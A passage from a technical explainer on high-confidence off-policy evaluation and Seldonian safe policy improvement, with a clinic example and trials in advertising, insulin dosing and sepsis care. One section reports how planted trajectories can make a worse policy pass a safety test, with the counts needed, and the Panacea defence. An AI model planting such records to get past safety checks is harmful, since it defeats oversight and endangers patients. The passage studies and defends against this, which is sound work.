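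These figures are pessimistic in assuming that every bad candidate passes as often as δ allows. Only candidates just below the threshold pass that often. Those far below it hardly ever pass, so wrongly accepted policies tend to be only slightly worse than required. An organisation that tests many policies can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. Waudby-Smith and colleagues discuss doing this for policies whose results depend on one another.

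### Setting the threshold

An organisation may set the threshold above the current policy's performance if changing policy is expensive, or below it if the new policy has advantages that the reward leaves out, such as using a cheaper drug.

Changing the threshold after seeing the bound does not raise the error rate. Suppose the clinic computes a bound of 0.51, misses its threshold of 0.52, and then decides that 0.50 is good enough. Accepting the candidate is a mistake only if its true average is below 0.50. In that case the bound of 0.51 was above the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. However, changing δ or the candidate after seeing the result does invalidate the guarantee.

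The current policy's performance is rarely known exactly. In the mountain-car experiments, Thomas and colleagues treated an estimate of it as a fixed number. If the current policy's true average is 0.52 but the clinic estimates it as 0.49 from a log, the clinic can accept a candidate with a true average of 0.50 and make its patients worse off, even though the candidate's bound was correct.

Jagerman and colleagues' Safe Exploration Algorithm allows for this uncertainty by accepting a new policy only when its lower bound reaches the current policy's upper bound. Each bound may fail with probability δ, so the error rate at any given time is at most 2δ. In the clinic, this rule would require about 820 patients by the large-sample formula, compared with 550 for a known threshold. Halving each bound's error rate, to bring the total back to 5 per cent, would require about 1,160.

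Bounding the difference between the two policies directly is more efficient. With G as the return and w as the importance weight, each record gets the score

w × G − G

whose expected value, with full support, is the candidate's improvement over the current policy. Chance successes raise both terms, so part of the variation cancels. The clinic needs only about 510 patients, fewer than with a known threshold, and the error rate is still δ. The score is never below −1, so adding 1 makes it suitable for strict bounds that need non-negative values.

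*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also tests the new policy's improvement over the baseline instead of comparing the new policy with a fixed number. Its search part proposes a policy that may abstain when the right action is unclear, leaving those cases to the baseline policy. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 per cent of the time.

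Jagerman and colleagues never observed a bad deployment in their simulated text-classification and document-ranking tasks. But when clicks on the ranked documents were nearly random, their algorithm never deployed a new policy. A version that compared estimates without bounds was also safe in every experiment and usually deployed policies sooner. Their proof also has a gap, because the algorithm updates the candidate with each new record and then computes the bounds from the same records. The theorem it relies on applies to a candidate chosen without those data.

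### Testing for harm instead of average reward

A policy can raise the average reward and still do something its users want to prevent. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the safety test to cover this. They write g(θ) for a measure of undesirable behaviour in a solution θ, scaled so that any value above 0 is unacceptable. If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

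Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

An algorithm that meets this condition is called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Returning "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable. The earlier test of average reward is the special case in which g is the threshold minus the policy's performance.

For decision policies, the user scores the harm in each recorded trajectory, for example 1 if it contains a dangerous event and 0 if it does not. The measure is then

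g = (expected harm under the new policy) − (expected harm under the initial policy)

The user only has to recognise harm in the records, not know what causes it. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate that should perform well and pass the test, then uses the other part to test whether g is at most 0. A later section describes a trial of this method on insulin dosing.

Suppose a severe reaction occurs in 1 per cent of the clinic's patients who receive A and 3 per cent of those who receive B. Then 1.2 per cent of patients have a reaction under the current policy, and 2.8 per cent would under the candidate. The candidate has the better success rate, but g is 0.016, so a Seldonian test should reject it. To keep the protection against missing support, the clinic should reweight the absence of a reaction rather than the reaction.

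Showing that a candidate is safer can take far more data than showing that it is more effective. If B caused reactions in only 0.5 per cent of patients, the candidate would lower the overall reaction rate from 0.95 to 0.55 per cent. The clinic would need about 6,600 patients to show this, by the large-sample formula, compared with 510 to show the improvement in success rates. A candidate exactly as harmful as the current policy would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. A user willing to accept such a candidate has to build a small tolerance into g.

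The user can impose several constraints, each with its own error rate. Requiring one candidate to pass several tests does not create a multiple-comparisons problem. A candidate that violates a constraint must pass every test, including the one for that constraint, so the chance of accepting it is at most that test's error rate. The problem arises only when several candidates are tested.

The framework also applies to algorithms that make predictions. One experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict university grades from entrance exams. The standard algorithms tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average prediction error between the two groups within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95 per cent confidence. Thomas and colleagues call a version quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false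 assumption, such as that averages are normally distributed.

Some requests are impossible to satisfy. UMass' *AI Safety*, the project's website, gives the example of several common definitions of fairness that no algorithm can meet at once, so the correct output is "No Solution Found". The framework does not protect against harms that the user didn't think to define. Later work listed in Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* extends the guarantees to changing environments and corrupted training data, and adds machine-checked proofs.

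### Restricting changes where data are thin

The safety test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so it can reject a candidate that is clearly better in common situations because its performance in rare ones is uncertain. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this by letting the new policy differ from the current one, the baseline, only where there are enough data. Despite its name, the method does not resample the log as the statistical bootstrap does.

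The analyst counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation and sets a minimum count, N. If an action's count is below N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest value, according to a model fitted to the log, among those with at least N records. Suppose the baseline chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some situation, and only C has fewer than N records. The new policy keeps C at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to A or B, whichever has the higher estimated value. If no action has enough records, the new policy is the same as the baseline in that situation.

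Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − modelled improvement

S and A are now the numbers of situations and actions, V is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor. The modelled improvement is how much better the new policy looks in the fitted model. The formula has no product of importance weights, so the amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

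But the guarantee is far too weak to explain the method's results. One test used a grid with 25 situations, four actions and γ = 0.95. Returns were at most 1, yet at N = 20, a value used in that test, and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action in each situation. In practice, researchers choose N by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, used 10 because it seemed to offer the best compromise.

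The experimental results are much better than the theorem suggests. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests 100,000 times and averaged performance over the worst 1 per cent of runs. On the grid, the baseline had a performance of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Optimising the fitted model without restrictions improved the average but often produced disastrous policies, because the model was unreliable for actions that appeared only once or twice. Baseline bootstrapping was safe except for slight failures with a low N and only ten trajectories. A variant that can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely recorded action performed better and was safer, although the proof does not cover it.

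Laroche and colleagues also compared their method with that of Thomas and colleagues, which was nearly safe on the grid but improved the policy less. They tried several error rates for the older method and reported the best result, which came from δ = 0.9, a setting that allows errors in nine logs out of ten. At the usual δ = 0.05, the older method would have changed the policy less often.

When the baseline was poor and the logs were small, baseline bootstrapping was too conservative, and unrestricted optimisation did better. The method also needs states that recur often enough to be counted and that contain all the information relevant to what happens next. For a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a similarity measure, but the theorem does not apply to that version. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke note in *Deep SPI* (2025) that existing guarantees for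 safe policy improvement still largely concern logged data and problems small enough to tabulate.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how many times more likely the new policy may be to take any given action than a known safe policy. As the limit rises, the resulting policy moves from nearly the safe policy to nearly the fully optimised one. The method starts with a low limit and raises it as long as the risk estimated from the safe policy's data, with an allowance for error, stays within the user's tolerance. It stops at the first failure, so it cannot skip past failing policies to a less restricted one that looks safe by luck.

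Their guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over the data the method might receive and the new policy's actions, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits how often the data lead to an unacceptable policy. For example, a method might produce a policy with no loss from nine logs in ten and a policy with a 20 per cent loss from the tenth. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, this method would satisfy the limit on expected loss but fail a Seldonian constraint at δ = 0.05, because one log in ten leads to a policy whose loss exceeds the tolerance.

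An analyst can also restrict the search with baseline bootstrapping or a limit on the probability ratio, then apply the safety test. Both restrictions keep the candidate closer to the logging policy, which reduces the variance of its reweighted returns and makes it more likely to pass. The test's guarantee does not depend on the search method, the fitted model or the choice of N.

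## When the assumptions fail

The safety test keeps its error rate no matter how the analyst searches for a candidate policy, but only if the assumptions about the log and the environment are true. A false assumption usually biases the estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. If the bias is upward, a larger log makes a wrong decision more likely, as it does with an optimistic model of the environment.

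### Unknown logging probabilities

Doctors do not decide by stated probabilities, so an analyst with hospital records has to estimate them.

Suppose the clinic's logging policy chose B with probability 0.05, but the analyst estimates this probability as 0.10. The candidate chooses B 90 per cent of the time, so a patient who received B should have a weight of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, but the analyst uses 0.9 / 0.10 = 9. This halves B's contribution, and the expected estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.37. The lower bound is still valid, but the clinic will probably reject a good candidate.

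Underestimating the probability is dangerous. If the true probability is 0.10 and the analyst estimates 0.05, the expected estimate is 1.31. This error is easy to notice because no average return can exceed 1, but a smaller error may go unnoticed. Suppose B succeeds only 45 per cent of the time, so the candidate's true average is 0.455 and the current policy's is 0.495. Estimating the probability as 0.08 instead of 0.10 raises the candidate's expected estimate to 0.555, and with a large enough log the clinic will nearly always accept the worse policy. Errors also multiply over a sequence of decisions. If every estimated probability is 10 per cent too low, the weight after 20 decisions is about eight times too high.

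The average weight, which should be close to 1, can reveal such errors. It would be about 0.56 in the first case, 1.90 in the second and 1.22 in the third. With 1,000 patients, 1.22 is only about two standard errors from 1. The check also misses errors that cancel, such as probabilities that are too high for one group of patients and too low for another.

If all patients are alike, the analyst can estimate each treatment's probability by counting how many patients received it. If 100 of 1,000 received B, its estimated probability is 0.10. Reweighting with these estimates gives Li and colleagues' simple estimator, which averages the outcomes for each treatment and has a lower variance. But every weight then depends on the whole log, so the proofs of the strict bounds no longer apply.

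A strict bound is still possible, but it is looser. The analyst replaces each estimated logging probability with its upper confidence limit, which makes the weights too small rather than too large. With 100 B patients in 1,000, the upper limit for B is about 0.12, so its weight falls from 9 to 7.5. The clinic's smoothed bound then falls from 0.51 to 0.43. Its error rate is at most 10 per cent, with 5 from the limits and 5 from the bound. This works with smoothing because smaller reweighted returns can only lower the smoothed bound, whereas they can raise a bound that uses the sample variance.

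When patients differ in many ways, the analyst needs a model of how the doctors chose treatments, and more data will not correct a model of the wrong form. Duan and Wang's linear method does not need logging probabilities, but it requires strong assumptions about value functions instead.

### Returns below the assumed minimum

The strict bounds also require the true minimum of the return. Suppose one in 100 patients who receive B dies, and the clinic scores a death as −50 and any other failure as 0. The true average is then 0.23 for the candidate and 0.47 for the current policy. About 37 per cent of logs of 1,000 patients contain no death from B. An analyst who takes the minimum from such a log will assume it is 0, typically get a smoothed bound of 0.51, and accept the candidate, even though nine times as many patients would die under it as under the current policy.

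The remedy is to take the limits from the reward's definition instead of the data. Rescaling with limits of −50 and 1 makes the bound valid, but a difference of 0.16 on the old scale becomes 0.003, so the clinic needs far more patients to detect it.

### Hidden causes

Doctors may choose a treatment because of something they see but do not record. If that factor also affects the outcome, it is an unobserved confounder and can make a harmful treatment look good.

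Suppose half of the clinic's patients are robust and half are frail, and the doctors can tell them apart but the log does not say which is which. B lowers every patient's chance of success by five percentage points, but the doctors give it mostly to robust patients:

| Patients | Chance of receiving B | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 15% | 80% | 75% |
| Frail | 5% | 30% | 25% |

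In a typical log of 10,000 patients, 1,000 receive B, with 625 successes, and 9,000 receive A, with 4,825 successes. The analyst sees that 10 per cent received B and uses the usual weights of 9 and 1/9. The estimate for the candidate is

(625 × 9 + 4,825 × 1/9) / 10,000 = 0.616

The candidate passes because its large-sample lower bound is 0.58 and the current policy's average is 0.545, but the candidate's true average is 0.505. Nothing in the log reveals the error. The average weight is exactly 1, and a clinic where all patients are alike and B really works better could produce the same records.

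Ordinary reweighting would give the right answer if the log contained the probability that applied to each patient, even if it did not record who was frail. A robust patient who received B would have a weight of 0.9 / 0.15 = 6 and a frail one 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and the expected estimate would be 0.505. This is another reason for software to store each probability when the decision is made.

In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue that unobserved confounders are almost always present when the logging policy is unknown. Clinicians act on observations and conversations that never reach the electronic record, and some automated systems at technology companies use information they do not log.

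### Bounds that allow for a hidden cause

The log cannot determine the candidate's performance if the hidden cause's influence is unlimited. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that, for two patients with the same records, the odds of receiving one action rather than another differ by a factor of at most Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, there is no hidden cause. In the example, the odds of receiving B are 0.15/0.85 for robust patients and 0.05/0.95 for frail ones, so Γ is about 3.35.

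If returns are never negative, the simplest valid correction divides every reweighted return by Γ. This is very pessimistic because it treats every outcome as distorted by the full amount in the same direction.

Their tighter bound applies when the hidden cause affects only one decision. It separates what the clinic observed from what it has to infer. One tenth of the patients received B, and 62.5 per cent of them succeeded. The clinic does not know how the other nine tenths would have fared with B, but their odds of success could be at most Γ times lower. If Γ is 2, the odds fall from 0.625/0.375 to half that, which corresponds to a success rate of 45.5 per cent. The lowest possible success rate if everyone received B is therefore

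0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.455 = 0.472

Doing the same for A and weighting the two results by the candidate's probabilities gives a lower limit of 0.476 on its performance. The table shows both corrections, without any margin for chance:

| Assumed Γ | Dividing by Γ | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 3.35 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The current policy's 0.545 needs no correction, because the clinic observed it directly. The tighter bound drops below 0.545 when Γ is about 1.4, a point called the design sensitivity, so the case for the candidate depends on the hidden cause being weaker than that. The log contains no information about the true Γ, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing a value with people who know how the decisions were made, such as the doctors.

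For longer sequences, the method reweights the other decisions as usual and uses regression to find the worst case for the affected decision. The computed bound is approximate, but it converges to the correct value as the log grows if the regression model has the right form.

One test used a sepsis simulator to compare a policy that always gives antibiotics at first with one that never does. A hidden factor that improved patients' prospects also raised the chance of antibiotics in the simulated log from 31 to 69 per cent, which corresponds to a Γ of 5. The tighter bounds showed that antibiotics were better for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, but the simple correction showed this only up to 1.75. An analyst who used the simple correction with the correct value of 5 could not have told which policy was better.

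A hidden cause that affects every decision is far worse than one that affects a single decision. Namkoong and colleagues describe a case where actions have no effect and half of the trajectories will succeed regardless. If Γ is 2, the logging policy takes action 1 with probability 0.59 in the trajectories that will succeed and 0.41 in the others. For a policy that always takes action 1, the estimate approaches 0.59 with one decision and 0.97 with ten, although the true value is 0.5 in both cases.

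Kallus and Zhou (2018) used limits on hidden causes to choose policies for single decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* bounds the whole distribution of losses at every sample size and allows for both hidden causes and errors in the model of the logging policy. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2024 on confidence intervals for processes with hidden causes and no fixed end.

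### A changing environment

Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees become only approximate if the environment changes. They note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. A shorter log is less out of date, but it contains less data, so the bound needs a wider margin for chance.

Suppose the bacteria the clinic treats are becoming resistant to B. B's success rate was 85 per cent in the first quarter of the year, then 75, 65 and 55. The average is 70 per cent, so the estimate for the candidate from the whole year's log is still 0.68. If the trend continues, B will succeed 45 per cent of the time next quarter, and the candidate will average 0.455, worse than the current policy's 0.495.

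An analyst can look for such a trend by comparing quarters. With 250 patients a quarter, about 25 receive B, and the successes among them fall from about 21 to 14. This drop suggests a trend but could still be due to chance. No comparison within the log can reveal a change that starts after the log ends. The candidate itself could cause such a change. For example, resistance might spread only once the clinic gives B to most of its patients.

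The analyst can instead estimate the candidate's performance separately for each quarter, which here gives 0.815, 0.725, 0.635 and 0.545, and extend the line to forecast 0.455 for the next quarter. This assumes that performance follows a trend of a known form, rather than that nothing changes. Chandak and colleagues (2020) extended the safety test to changing environments, and according to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), their method still searches for a candidate and then tests it.

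Forecasting takes much more data. For a straight line through four quarters, the forecast is

−0.5 × first + 0 × second + 0.5 × third + 1 × fourth

and its variance is about six times that of the plain average. If nothing is in fact changing, the clinic needs six times as many patients for the same precision.

The negative coefficient also removes the protection against missing support. If the clinic never used B in the first quarter, the estimate for that quarter would be 0.05 instead of 0.815, and the forecast would rise from 0.455 to 0.84. The analyst should therefore check support separately for each period.

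### Records that depend on one another

The strict bounds in their basic form treat trajectories as independent. Suppose the clinic's 1,000 records come from only 200 patients, each with five visits and the same treatment and outcome every time. The large-sample formula would subtract 0.12 from the estimate when it should subtract 0.27, and a bound meant to be too high only 5 per cent of the time would be too high about 23 per cent of the time. Treating all of a patient's visits as one trajectory fixes this, but leaves 200 records instead of 1,000.

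Records also depend on one another when the logging policy learns from earlier outcomes. The betting bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues already allow for this by using the logging probabilities at the time of each decision. The smoothed bound remains strict with the same weights, because its proof requires only that the next reweighted return has an expected value no higher than the candidate's performance, whatever happened to earlier patients. Hoeffding's bound also has a version for such data. Maurer and Pontil's proof requires independent values, so the truncation theorem that relies on it does not carry over directly. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable here because resampling the trajectories loses the order in which the policy learned from them.

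When an algorithm chooses actions based on earlier outcomes, the plain average of the outcomes for each action can be biased. Suppose an algorithm tries a treatment that works half the time, and tries it once more only if the first patient recovers. The success rate in the log is 0 per cent with probability 0.5, 50 per cent with probability 0.25 and 100 per cent with probability 0.25, so it averages 37.5 per cent instead of 50.

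If logging is adaptive and the analyst splits the log at random into search and test data, the candidate policy depends indirectly on the test data, as it does in Daedalus2. The analyst can avoid this by searching the earlier records for a candidate and testing it on the later ones with a betting or smoothed bound.

### Corrupted and planted records

A few fabricated trajectories can defeat the safety test. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas study an attacker who adds them to the test data so that a policy worse than the current one will pass. The attacker does best by adding copies of the trajectory with the largest possible importance weight and giving it a return of 1.

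They tried this on a small grid problem and a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 genuine records each. In the simulator, the current policy had an average return of about 0.218 and the bad policy 0.145. The safety test used Hoeffding's inequality. The bad policy passed after 49 planted records, about 3 per cent of the data, with ordinary importance sampling, and after one planted record with weighted importance sampling.

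The weighted estimator fails so quickly because one enormous weight can outweigh all the genuine records, which brings the estimate close to 1. The figure of 49 follows from Hoeffding's formula. Write b for the largest possible reweighted return and N for the number of records, including k planted ones. The planted records raise the average by about kb/N, while the margin at δ = 0.05 is b × √(1.5/N). Both are proportional to b, so when b is large the attack succeeds once

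k > √(1.5 × N)

Manipulating the bound would take just over 48 planted records in a log of about 1,550, and about 390 in a log of 100,000, which is a much smaller share. The same calculation for the empirical Bernstein bound gives about 22 for any large log, so the bound that needs less genuine data is also easier to manipulate.

False records can arise without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas compare the 49 records to a morning of data from a wrongly configured insulin pump. The analyst may not recognise false records, because they can look just like rare but genuine events. Deleting everything unusual would also delete real evidence.

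Their defence, Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user states the largest number of false records the log might contain, k, and the largest amount by which they may raise the bound, α. For n genuine records and Hoeffding's inequality, the cap is

α / [ √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k))) + k / (n + k) ]

With 1,500 records and α = 0.1, the cap is about 148 for one false record, 15 for ten and 3 for 49. To keep the original guarantee, the user has to raise the threshold by α. In the experiments with ordinary importance sampling and α = 0.1, the bad policy did not pass with any number of planted records tested. With weighted importance sampling and α = 0.01, the attack on the diabetes simulator needed 65 records instead of one.

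However, the cap also applies to genuine records. To protect its 1,000 records against ten false ones at α = 0.05, the clinic would need a cap of about 5, which is low enough to make the clinic reject the better treatment policy. Panacea's guarantee holds only if the log contains no more than k false records, where k is a number the user supplies.

### Errors in the proofs and the software

Published proofs may also contain mistakes. In this field, the limit for repeated improvement was misprinted, and the proof of the self-normalised bound had to be corrected. *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) proves the method's mathematics in HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof. It covers importance sampling, including problems that mix discrete and continuous probabilities, and adds concentration inequalities to HOL4's library. Such a proof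 has to state all its assumptions, but it cannot show that they are true of a particular hospital.

A correct theorem does not guarantee correct code. In *End-to-end Verification of Code for Statistical Tests*, Moss, Norrish and Yeager point out that the theorems concern exact numbers, while computers round after each operation. Because rounding errors can accumulate without limit, the researchers summed a million random numbers in each of 10,000 trials and compared the results with accurate sums. Some algorithms give the closest possible answer, but programmers seldom use them. Moss and colleagues aim to verify every step from the theorem to the compiled code.

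Rounding can become a problem with long trajectories. If every logged action had a probability of 0.1, the product over 330 decisions would be too small for standard double-precision arithmetic, so the computer would store it as zero and dividing by it would fail. Adding the logarithms of the ratios avoids this.

Simulation can catch many programming errors. The analyst generates, say, 1,000 logs from an environment where the candidate's true average is known, and counts how often the computed bound exceeds that average. At δ = 0.05, a count far above 50 means something is wrong. This test would probably reveal an inverted weight, but it can't reveal a mistake that appears only in the real records.

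### Harms the reward leaves out

Ozisik and Thomas stress that the mathematical guarantees do not replace medical oversight. One reason is that the recorded reward may leave out the harm. Suppose B damages the kidneys of 2 per cent of patients who receive it, but the damage appears only after two years, and the clinic scores each patient after 30 days. The candidate policy would raise kidney damage from 2 to 18 patients in every 1,000. The lower bound on 30-day success would still be correct if the logging probabilities were exact, the environment stable and the code free of errors. Every entry in the log would be the same if B were harmless, so no calculation from that log can detect the damage. The clinic would have to follow its patients for longer or learn of the danger from another source.

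## Trials in advertising, insulin dosing and sepsis care

Researchers have tried high-confidence evaluation on advertising, insulin dosing and sepsis treatment. The advertising and insulin trials used simulators, where most of the assumptions about the log are true by construction. The sepsis study used real hospital records, for which several of those assumptions are doubtful.

### Advertising

In their 2015 paper on high-confidence evaluation, Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator of users to data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had several hundred thousand visitors a day. They ran the experiment in the simulator and did not compute a bound from the site's own log.

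The simulator describes each user with 31 numbers. For each user, a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement 20 times, and each click earns a reward of 1. If the policy chooses at random, users click on about 0.38 per cent of the advertisements, so most trajectories have a return of zero.

The current policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. A candidate policy produced by a learning algorithm at Adobe, where the researchers worked, averaged about 0.086, or 12 per cent more. Thomas and colleagues measured these averages by running each policy a million times in the simulator. They then used the truncation theorem, which caps large reweighted returns, to see how much of the improvement they could have proved from the current policy's log.

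| Trajectories | 95% lower bound | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million from the current policy | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million from the current policy | 0.0803 | 5% |
| The same 5 million and 1 million from the candidate | 0.081 (printed as 0.81) | 6% |

Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22.

The paper says the last million trajectories came from a deployment of the candidate, but this deployment was also in the simulator. The printed bound of 0.81 must be a misprint, since it is more than nine times the candidate's true average. The intended bound can be estimated from the margin, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, from 0.009 with 2 million trajectories to 0.0057 with 5 million. Another million trajectories with very little variance should reduce the margin to about 0.0048, which gives a bound of about 0.081.

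Pooling the two logs wasted much of the information in the new log. If clicks are roughly independent, the empirical Bernstein bound from the candidate policy's own million trajectories would be about 0.085. The pooled bound is lower because it gives the highly variable reweighted returns as much influence as the new returns.

Thomas and colleagues collected the extra 3 million trajectories because an improvement of 0.7 per cent might not justify the cost of changing the policy. But each recalculation has its own 5 per cent error rate, so the chance that at least one of the three bounds is wrong could be as high as 15 per cent.

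A direct trial would have needed far fewer users. If clicks are independent, the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 34,000 trajectories from the candidate itself to show that it beats 0.0765, compared with 2 million from the log. Even if the candidate had earned no clicks, the site would have lost only about 2,600 in a trial of that size. The log already exists, but a large advertiser may find the risk of a small live trial acceptable. The case for using logs is stronger in medicine, where a bad trial can injure people.

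Thomas and colleagues point to the site's traffic as a sign that 2 million trajectories is realistic. But each trajectory contains 20 advertisements shown to the same user, so collecting that many trajectories could take much longer than the daily visitor count suggests.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues repeated the simulated advertising study with data from another company. This time the algorithm searched for its own candidate policies and improved the policy repeatedly. Even with the strict bound, it needed no more than about 3,000 trajectories to change the policy. One likely reason is that it searched for candidates that would pass the test, whereas the first study tested a candidate that was already given.

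The algorithm never accepted a bad policy in the advertising task, but the results are averages over only ten runs, and ten runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent per run.

Both studies show that the bounds can detect an improvement when rewards are rare and decisions come in sequences, but not that the bounds would have been correct for the real websites. In the simulator, users behave the same way during the logging and the test, and the log contains the exact logging probabilities. If the simulator misrepresented how users respond to advertisements, the averages treated as true when checking the bounds would contain the same error.

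### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to stop their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes it fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A bolus calculator recommends a dose using a formula such as

dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per decilitre, with a target of 108, and carbohydrate is measured in grams. CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. For someone with a blood sugar of 150 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5 give a dose of 9.4 units, while a CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10 give 11.3 units. For the simulated patient in the main trial, the first pair of settings was nearly optimal and the second caused frequent episodes of low blood sugar.

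In their 2019 paper on the Seldonian framework, which lets users set limits on harm, Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could adjust insulin dosing settings without increasing low blood sugar. They used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The simulated patient ate three meals of random size at random times each day.

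Each day was one trajectory. The researchers assumed a doctor had proposed a range for each setting, from 8.5 to 11 for CR and from 10 to 15 for CF. The current policy drew a new pair of settings at random from these ranges every day. Each of the 27 candidates also drew its settings at random, but from a smaller region covering a quarter of the original area.

This design avoids the long products of importance weights that make most sequential problems difficult. The policy's only random choice is the pair of settings it picks once a day, so each day has one weight, however many meals the patient eats. The weight is zero if the pair lies outside a candidate's region and the same for every pair inside it. The researchers' version of importance sampling therefore reduces to a plain average over the days whose settings the candidate could have chosen. With 75 days of data, each candidate's average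 covers about 19 days.

The algorithm gave each day two scores. The return penalised the squared distance of blood sugar from a target of 108, twice as heavily below the target as above it. The harm score included only the penalty for blood sugar below 108, and higher values meant less harm. A candidate policy passed the test if the lower bound on its harm score was at least as high as an upper bound on the current policy's. The algorithm then chose the passing candidate with the highest estimated return.

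The trial tested all 27 candidate policies on the same data, so it divided the permitted error rate of 0.05 among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy. The bounds came from the t-test and are approximate. A model of a similar patient helped reduce the variance, but the results were only slightly weaker without it.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on one simulated adult, each with up to a year of data. The algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found an improvement with only a month of data, and it always found one with about 180 days.

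Without the safety test, the same method always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often increased low blood sugar. After about 75 days, the new policy did so no more than about 5 per cent of the time. The version with the test began to return new policies frequently at about the same point, so the test caused little delay. It was most useful in the first two or three months, when the method without it was dangerous.

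With no errors in 200 trials, the true error rate for a given amount of data is probably below about 1.5 per cent. Thomas and colleagues also tested all ten adults in the simulator under several definitions of harm, with 32 trials for each combination. The observed error rates stayed well below 5 per cent, but 32 trials without an error can only show that the true rate is below about 9 per cent.

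The t-test could do worse for a patient with rare but severe episodes. The harm score is usually near zero but occasionally very low, and this long lower tail makes the t-test overconfident. Suppose a candidate policy causes a severe episode on one day in 50. About 68 per cent of logs with 19 relevant days would contain no such episode, making the policy look safer than it is.

The results also depended on which harm the algorithm was set to prevent. In the main trial, the new policies reduced low blood sugar but increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar. When the researchers set the algorithm to prevent an increase in high blood sugar instead, it returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 candidates would have either increased high blood sugar or lowered the average return. Without the test, the algorithm still returned policies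 that increased high blood sugar, even with a year of data.

Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. Their calculator ignores insulin still active from earlier doses, and the simulation leaves out physical activity. The method also treats days as independent, although the paper notes that repeated episodes of low blood sugar make later ones harder to notice. Collecting the log would also be risky for a real patient, who would have to use randomly chosen settings for months, including some that cause frequent low blood sugar.

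### Sepsis care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors usually give intravenous fluids first and add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if fluids are not enough. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.

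*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in 2018, presented a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals.

The records covered up to 72 hours per patient, divided into four-hour blocks, with one decision per block and so at most 18 decisions. The researchers grouped patients with similar measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and treated each group as a situation. Each action was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The reward depended only on whether the patient survived, and returns ranged from −100 to 100.

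The researchers built 500 models by grouping the patients in 500 different ways, each time using 80 per cent of the admissions from the teaching hospital, and derived a policy from each model. They then used weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap on the remaining 3,417 admissions to calculate a 95 per cent lower bound for each policy, and chose the policy with the highest bound.

That bound no longer has a 5 per cent error rate, because it was chosen as the highest of 500. A union bound would correct for this by testing each policy at an error rate of 0.0001, but the 2,000 resamplings used elsewhere in the study are too few to measure a rate that small. Komorowski and colleagues dealt with the problem by testing the chosen policy on the other hospitals' records, which they had not used to choose it. On those records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the new policy and 56.9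 for the doctors' treatment.

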